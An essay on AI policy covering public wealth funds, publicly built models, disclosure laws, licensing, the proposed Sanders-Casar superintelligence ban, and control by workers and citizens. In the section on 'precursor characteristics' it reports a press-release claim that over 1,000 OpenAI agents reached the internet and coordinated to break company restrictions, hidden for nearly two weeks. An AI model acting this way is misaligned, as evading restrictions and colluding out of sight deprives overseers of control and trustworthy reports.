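In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. By July, according to Quartz (2026), it was proposing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each put 5% of their equity into a government fund like Alaska's. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the other companies had indicated they would join, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary.

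Anthropic has proposed national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. The Sanders bill quotes Anthropic as wanting these funds partly to "shape the sector's behavior". The company has also supported accounts that would give people capital before AI's gains arrive. Dario Amodei has written that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, taxes on the companies that benefit could pay for a basic income.

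The table compares the Sanders bill with a 5% stake in the two largest specialist AI companies, using OpenAI's value of $852 billion and Anthropic's share price on 20 November.

| Proposal | Value of the public's shares | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill, paying 5% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| Sanders bill, if AI shares lose half their value | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
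| Sanders bill, if companies pay dividends of 1% | $7 trillion | $70 billion | $206 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic, paying 5% | $118 billion | $5.9 billion | $17 |

Including Google and Meta would raise the last figure, but a 5% stake can't produce much income unless the companies become many times more valuable. The stake also couldn't block a decision, even if the shares carried votes.

Giving the government a stake would also benefit the companies, while each member of the public would receive very little money. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The offer became public days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6. Prospect suggests that Sam Altman may see 5% as cheap insurance against regulation. Nobody outside the talks can know his motive, but the government would have a conflict of interest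 regardless.

### What publicly built AI looks like

Public AI means models, computing power or data that are publicly funded, accountable to public institutions and used for public purposes. Sanders and Schneier want an "AI Public Option", in which government models compete with private ones, much as a public health insurer might compete with private insurers. Companies would have to at least match the public model to win customers. Sanders and Schneier distinguish this from "sovereign AI", a label that technology companies use when selling data centres to governments. A country can pay for these data centres without controlling anything that runs in them.

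Their main example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The developers published the model's parameters, its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. They excluded websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect their content. About 40% of the training text is in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh. Anyone may use the model, including businesses.

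Apertus cost very little by the industry's standards. The wider research programme behind it had CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, plus time on a public supercomputer that had already cost about CHF 100 million. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about three times as many. Apertus would fall below the threshold for a taxable AI service in the Sanders bill.

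In its makers' own tests, Apertus roughly matched a Meta model of the same size from July 2024 on general language tasks and was weaker at mathematics and programming. That put it more than a year behind when it appeared, and the leading models have improved a great deal since. Sanders and Schneier concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though they think it far surpasses them in transparency and respect for copyright. They also say it suggests how public institutions could put competitive pressure on companies, but it is hard to see any such pressure so far. Companies have no reason to change their behaviour because of a rival their customers wouldn't switch to, and customers already have a cheap and much stronger alternative in Chinese open-weight models. Apertus does let outsiders inspect its contents, which matters more to a court or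 a hospital than to most people using a chatbot for everyday tasks.

Apertus is publicly funded, but researchers chose its purposes. The Swiss citizens' assembly on AI would have been a natural body to consult about what a Swiss model should be for.

The US National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, gives researchers access to computing power, data and models they couldn't otherwise afford. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, which is about two weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, supported partly by industry donations. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. By mid-2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams, and the foundation was offering up to $35 million over five years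 for a centre to run a lasting version.

Researchers propose NAIRR's projects and reviewers choose among them, so the program serves many purposes, though the public sets none of them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want this kind of variety of purposes. But NAIRR doesn't make researchers independent of the large companies. A university team that uses donated Microsoft credits to study AI's harms can do honest work, but it depends on Microsoft continuing to donate.

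California's version, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, gives workers a formal role in its design. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, proposed the cluster in September 2025. A consortium of 14 people, with seats for universities, labour organisations, public-interest advocates and technical experts, must design it and report by 1 January 2027. CalCompute has the best arrangements of any of these projects for choosing public purposes, but it has no computer. The law provides no money for it, and the CalCompute section takes effect only when the legislature does.

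The European Union is paying €20.6 million of the €37.4 million budget of OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project that began in February 2025. Twenty universities, companies and computing centres are working on open models for all the EU's official languages. Its early results have been mostly small reference models, which help researchers compare training data. Public money can fill a gap in languages such as Maltese, which has about half a million speakers and which companies have little reason to put much effort into. But large companies' general models already handle most European languages well, and these companies improve their models faster than a consortium of twenty organisations that have to agree on a plan.

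Europe's most successful public AI may be a weather forecasting system, though few people think of it as AI policy. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which 35 states support, began running the system daily in February 2025 alongside its older physics-based one. The centre found the AI system up to 20% better on some measures, and it uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Huawei helped make this possible by showing in 2023 that the approach worked, with models trained on decades of weather records that the centre had compiled and given away. The centre can work near the frontier of its field, on a budget that is small by AI companies' standards, because its purpose is specific and it owns the best data.

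### Matching the frontier or choosing public purposes

Supporters of a frontier-scale public project can point to the failures of specialised research, such as the theorem-proving work of Timothy Gowers's group. A public laboratory that builds a tool for reading tax law may find that next year's commercial model does the job better without being designed for it. Schools and courts that depend on private models must also accept the owners' decisions on prices and safeguards. On this view, a public option gives the government bargaining power only if it is good enough that people would choose it.

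The cost of a public project would be enormous but conceivable. Anthropic's computing commitments come to about $800 billion over several years. The Apollo programme cost more than $250 billion in today's money, and several countries could share the cost of an AI project. Some supporters point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, though its budget is little more than a billion Swiss francs a year. A public project could also save money by staying some months behind the leading companies, as Chinese developers have.

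Governments might spend the money badly. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* warns that politicians would attach conditions to a public data centre, such as union staff or American-made equipment, that would make it cost more and take longer. This has happened with other public projects. But supporters of public AI often want some of those conditions, and a public laboratory that considered only speed and price would differ little from a private one.

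Critics of AGI object that a public laboratory built to match the frontier companies would follow a direction those companies had already chosen. To keep up with OpenAI, it would need the same chips and, before long, much the same targets. The public would own a competitor in a race it had not decided to hold, and the laboratory's director would tell legislators that it couldn't slow down because of OpenAI, just as the companies now say they can't because of China.

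Funding specific purposes avoids this. A government could ask for earlier flood warnings, better speech recognition for people with disabilities or a tool that helps nurses spot infections, and check after a few years whether it had got them. It could also fund datasets. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that scientists had been building since 1971, largely with public funding. Nobody could have trained AlphaFold without a collection like this, which no company would have spent fifty years assembling.

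The weakness of this approach is that some of the chosen purposes will turn out to need a general model. Singapore's publicly funded SEA-LION project deals with this by adapting open-weight models from companies such as Google and Alibaba to the languages of South-East Asia. This gives a small country a much more capable model than it could afford to build alone, but it depends on those companies continuing to give their models away, and it can't undo their choices of training data. A hospital that needs to know exactly what data its software was trained on would be better off with Apertus, even though Apertus is less capable.

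The choice depends partly on governments' main concern. Governments that mainly fear dependence on a few suppliers need models close to the frontier, and borrowed models may be enough for now. Paying for a second attempt at AGI makes little sense if they mainly object to it as a use of money and talent. The weather centre's member states never had to settle that argument, because they knew they wanted weather forecasts.

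## Legal limits and control by citizens and workers

A publicly built weather model leaves private companies free to keep pursuing AGI. To stop or redirect them, people outside the companies need the power to refuse, which a law or contract can give them. The table arranges the main proposals by how much control they move from companies to the public.

| Measure | Who decides whether to go ahead | Who can refuse | What happens if a company disobeys |
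|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company | The company | Bad publicity |
| Disclosure and audits | The company, after showing others what it is doing | Nobody outside the company | Fines for hiding information |
| Licences | A regulator | The regulator | Fines, prosecution or loss of the licence |
| Ban until the public agrees | The public, by whatever procedure the law sets | The public | Prosecution |
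| Permanent ban | The legislature, when it passes the law | The legislature, until it repeals the law | Prosecution |

### Promises, the White House accord and the Manchester Compact

Several companies have promised to stop development in certain circumstances. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta as saying it would "stop development" and OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders complains that all three are racing ahead anyway. But each company judges for itself whether those circumstances have arisen, so it could keep its promise without ever pausing.

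An AI company can reorganise the staff who judge how dangerous its models are. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous level on its own scale. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from the following week that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed such dangers. OpenAI may have moved the work elsewhere in the company, but nobody outside had the power to object.

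The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. President Trump has put a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force in charge, but it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). A company that broke the agreement wouldn't violate any law, though it would embarrass the president, which may deter a business that wants federal contracts.

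Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may let the industry set up its own regulator for safety and security standards. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for American stockbrokers. That body can expel a firm from the business, and the commission can overrule it. Both powers rest on laws that Congress passed, and Congress would have to act again to create the same powers for the AI industry.

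Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he announced it on 30 November and wants to negotiate it in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 can't make law, so each country would have to turn the compact's principles into its own rules. Forkast reports that in September all 20 members endorsed a rather different set of principles, the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating regulators specifically for AI.

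Neither agreement addresses whether anyone should build AGI. All six companies could meet every term of the accord while pursuing superintelligence as fast as their auditors could keep up. The compact comes a little closer, since Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That principle would forbid superintelligence if nobody can control it. But OpenAI already accepts the principle and still considers it imperative to build smarter AI, so the compact's effect would depend on who judges whether a company has kept control.

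### Laws that make companies disclose

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A company that violates the law or its own published plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in about $1 million every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Publicity may matter more than the fines, because journalists, investors and employees can compare a company's conduct with its plan. However, each company writes its own plan and can promise very little in it.

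The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission can fine these makers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic. It can also tell a company to withdraw a model, so the law goes beyond requiring disclosure.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department set up a testing programme for advanced AI, which developers would have to take part in before releasing a model. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty as at least $1 million for each day of violation; $1 million is about half a per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue. A company could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The bill would therefore leave release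 decisions to the companies for now, while giving Congress much better evidence for a later decision.

### A licence and a pause

Under a licensing system, a company may not go ahead until a regulator agrees. On 3 September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that combines licensing with a permanent ban on superintelligence. They published the text on 23 September.

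The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would also need a charter from the department, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

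A regulator that can refuse only at release can keep a dangerous model from customers, but it can't stop the company from using the model internally. OpenAI wants an automated researcher mainly to speed up its own research, so it could get much of the benefit without releasing anything. The department would learn what was coming from the plans companies would have to submit, but officials could reject a plan only if the rules they wrote allowed it.

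Until those rules exist, the bill would pause work on any system that takes 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations to train. GPT-4 took roughly twice that many, so the pause would apply even to new models far behind the frontier. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The pause would not cover a small model for reading X-rays, but it would cover a general model of GPT-4's size, even one intended only for hospitals.

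The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which gives the president much influence over its length. Presidents choose cabinet secretaries, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them at will. A president who disliked limits on AI could appoint a secretary who agreed, approve loose rules and end the pause within months, while one who disliked AI could prolong it for years by leaving posts empty. Voters would affect the outcome only by electing the president and Congress, as they do with most federal decisions.

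### A ban that the public can lift

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would give the public a more direct role. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's publication on 22 October 2025. It has since gathered 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

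The two conditions would give scientists and the public a veto each. People could refuse superintelligence because they didn't want to live with it, even if every expert agreed that it was safe. The prohibition would also stay if people were eager for superintelligence but the experts were divided. The second condition, public support, makes the statement a public-interest proposal as well as a safety proposal, and it is close to the "democratic greenlight" that Lazar and Pascal want.

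The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, denies that this is a ban "in the usual sense". In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), he describes it as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description fits the first condition but not the second, under which a company with a perfectly safe design would still have to wait for public support.

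The statement doesn't define strong buy-in. It could be measured by an opinion poll, a vote in Congress or a referendum, and the public could be Americans or everyone on Earth. The threshold matters too. In FLI's poll, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If those people never changed their minds and everyone else came to support it, support would reach 70%, barely enough to meet a two-thirds requirement. Whoever measured the buy-in would also have a lot of influence. When the statement came out, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently because only 5% had chosen the fastest option. A company could use the same method to say that 70% of Americans hadn't ruled out superintelligence.

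A law based on the statement would therefore have to specify a procedure. The statement itself is not legally binding.

### A permanent ban, and what it would forbid

Sanders and Casar's bill sets no condition for ending its ban on superintelligence. Congress could still repeal the ban, so "permanent" means that supporters of superintelligence would have to win a vote to lift it.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from 3 September, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. Prosecutors might hesitate to dissolve a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that many people's pensions are invested in. The threat of prison is more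 credible, and it applies to the executives and engineers who make the decisions.

A law with such penalties needs to define clearly what it forbids, but the definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The first summary included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is closer to what most people call AGI. In the text of 23 September, as Stan describes it, the system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions add a second test, for systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a much higher threshold, describing systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

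Suppose a model proves theorems better than any mathematician but does nothing else better than people. If a court divided cognitive work into ten domains, including mathematics, the model would exceed people in only one and would be legal under the September text. But that text refers to domains *or* tasks, and mathematics contains thousands of tasks. A prosecutor who relied on a list with many mathematical problems could argue that the model beat people at most of the tasks on it.

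Real models make the problem harder because, besides doing mathematics, they translate, write software and answer medical questions, often better than a typical adult could. They still do badly at some open-ended work, such as writing the research papers that Kapoor and colleagues had experts review. A model that beats the best specialists in one of the ten domains and the typical adult in seven is superintelligent if "human performance" means a typical adult's, but not if it means a specialist's. Under the first summary, the answer also depends on what engineers could add, because that summary covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Software alone made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

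American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it prohibits. The bill's supporters could reply that the department would write exact tests. It could borrow from Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and forbid, for instance, systems that reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks in a published list. That rule would be enforceable, but someone would still have to choose the tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would point out that this is a choice about values, though officials would at least be making it in public.

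The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. Sanders's press release gives this objection some support. According to the release, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Agents that hide their actions from their supervisors can evidently deceive people.

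Sanders could answer that this is a reason for the law. According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and people don't usually defend a faulty product by saying it is already on sale. The answer works for helping to design weapons, which developers can try to train out of a model. It works less well for deception, because writing a detective novel or playing poker requires the ability to mislead someone. A rule against deceiving users or supervisors would be narrower and easier to obey.

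Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposes the bill even though he told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI safety, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the bill. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes Sanders comparing this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. That treaty required both countries to give up missiles, whereas the ban would bind American companies whether or not China agreed to anything.

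### What workers can refuse

Workers can limit how employers use AI without a new law. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that restricts the use of AI in their work. Studios may not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work, which protects writers' credit and pay. They also may not require a writer to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them was produced by AI. A writer who thinks a studio has broken these terms can take the dispute to arbitration.

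The contract gave the writers the power to refuse, and they got it because studios couldn't make most of their programmes without them. But a studio could obey every term and still order fewer scripts. The two sides also didn't settle whether studios may train AI on existing scripts, a practice Acemoglu and colleagues would call expertise theft.

German workers have similar powers by law. In a workplace with an elected works council, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Because most software records what its users do, this requirement covers a great deal of AI. Since 2021, a council assessing an AI system has also been able to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense.

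A case in Hamburg shows the limits of a works council's power. In January 2024 the labour court there rejected a council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through a web browser with their own private accounts. The employer couldn't see what anyone typed, so it wasn't monitoring them. The law protects workers much less against replacement than against surveillance. When an employer plans large job cuts, the council can demand negotiations and force the employer to pay compensation, but it can't forbid the cuts.

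Workers could also have seats on company boards. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. The shareholders' side in effect chooses the chair, who can break a tie, so workers can debate and delay a decision but usually can't block it. Some opponents fear that worker directors would resist new machinery. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German firms formed before and after a 1994 reform that ended worker seats for new smaller companies. Firms with worker directors invested more and paid about the same wages.

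Worker directors at an AI company would represent staff with unusual interests, since many employees own very valuable shares. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. An OpenAI engineer on the board wouldn't necessarily represent the interests of a nurse whose hospital buys the model. Some staff do oppose the goal of building AGI, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the Sanders and Casar bill. But as long as these opponents are a minority, their colleagues probably wouldn't elect them to the board.

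Bargaining by workers at the companies that buy AI may therefore do more to change what laboratories build. If hospitals, studios and banks all needed their employees' consent to replace them with AI, laboratories would sell more systems that help employees and fewer that replace them. Unions would not have to persuade the AI companies themselves, but they would need a very large number of contracts with employers, and most American private-sector workers have no union to negotiate one.

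### Votes and assemblies with legal force

Citizens have sometimes stopped a large technology project after companies had finished building it. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, the station never opened, and parliament banned nuclear power later that year. The vote could stop the station because the government had agreed to hold it before switching the reactor on and the result was binding. Austria's neighbours went on building reactors, some of them near the border.

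A vote on AGI would be harder to enforce than a vote on a nuclear power station, because an AI company can train its next model in another country. It would also be harder to time, because AI has no clear equivalent to switching on a reactor. The licences in the Sanders and Casar bill would create such a moment. Congress could, for example, bar the department from approving any system above a certain level until voters or their representatives have agreed.

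Citizens' assemblies usually have less power than this. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has set topics for assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations but can reject them if it explains why. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019 citizens' convention on climate "without filter". He could break that promise, as an AI company can break its own, and he rejected some proposals himself while his government weakened others.

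A law could give an assembly binding power, such as the right to keep the pause in force. One objection is that a few dozen people whom nobody elected shouldn't bind a whole country. Juries do bind other people, but each decides a single case under a law that somebody else wrote. Most of the objection would be met if the assembly heard the evidence and wrote the question, and everyone then voted on the answer, much as happened in Ireland with abortion. The assembly's binding power would then be limited to ensuring that the vote took place.

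### Capture, large firms and the power of the state

Regulators often come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. The risk is high in AI because the companies employ many of the people who understand the technology and can pay them far more than a government would. Officials who hope to work at a company such as OpenAI have a reason to regulate it leniently. Congress could ban officials from taking such jobs for several years, as Sanders's separate wealth fund bill does for its commissioners. A flat ban on a kind of system is also less vulnerable to capture than licensing, since officials have no applications to approve. Companies would then concentrate on influencing how the law defines the banned systems.

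Some people worry that licences protect the firms that already have them, because large companies have the lawyers to handle paperwork that would ruin a start-up. This matters less at the frontier than in most industries, because a newcomer that can afford billions of dollars for chips can probably afford lawyers. The pause is a bigger problem, because established companies would presumably keep selling the models they have while nobody could train a new rival above the threshold. That is close to the truce that Doctorow suspects the companies want. A short pause would do little harm of this kind, but a long one would need to come with price controls or rules requiring companies to give others access to their models.

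Many people besides libertarians fear what a government could do with a department that decides who may build advanced AI. A president could give charters to friends and withhold them from critics. The bill's summary says that no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but it doesn't mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies. If they were exempt, the ban would replace a race between companies with a government monopoly, which wouldn't address worries about concentrated power.

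However, the state already uses such power. The US government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026 without any licensing law, and under the accord the president oversees the companies while also praising them. A statute could at least set out the grounds for refusing a licence, require officials to publish their reasons and let a company appeal to a court. Courts work slowly and tend to defer to the government on national security, so these protections would be weaker for AI than for a restaurant licence.

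### An alliance between two kinds of critic

People who fear that AI will concentrate power and people who fear that it will cause a catastrophe used to treat each other's concerns as a distraction, but they now sign the same documents. The introduction to the Statement on Superintelligence lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and human extinction as concerns. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are best known for warning about catastrophe, and Daron Acemoglu, who mostly criticizes what automation does to workers. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama, also signed it.

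Sanders has brought the two arguments together more than any other politician. His March 2026 bill would pause data-centre construction until Congress passed laws on safety review, worker and environmental protection, and community approval, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Each group of critics would get something it wanted before construction could resume. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes in its findings the Statement on Superintelligence and a 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause and said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". When Sanders announced the September bill, he warned about both machines that humans can't control and "oligarchs". Randi Weingarten's call for a pause combines similar arguments.

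Bernie Sanders has floated a ban on superintelligent AI, but not everyone has joined him. Walker (2026) observes that Sanders has sided with people who think AI could cause a literal apocalypse, while others regard that fear as more hype. The AI Now Institute has made a similar criticism, although it also wants tighter control of AI companies.

The allies also want different things once the immediate danger has passed. Bengio wants scientists to find out how to build systems that can't harm people, "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and wants the public to have a much stronger say. If the scientists succeeded, he could support building it. Someone who objects to a few owners controlling the most valuable machine in history would object more strongly if the machine worked. The allies could disagree sooner about who should hold the technology. People who mainly fear an accident or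 an attack might prefer two heavily guarded laboratories to two hundred, while those who mainly fear concentrated power would prefer the two hundred.

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would expose these differences. Suppose a company applied to release a model that had passed every safety test, couldn't help anyone build a weapon, shut down when told to, and could do the work of most accountants. Critics who fear catastrophe would have no reason to oppose its release. The accountants' case against it would depend on whether Congress had told the department to consider jobs, and the sponsors' summary describes the department's rules as safety rules.
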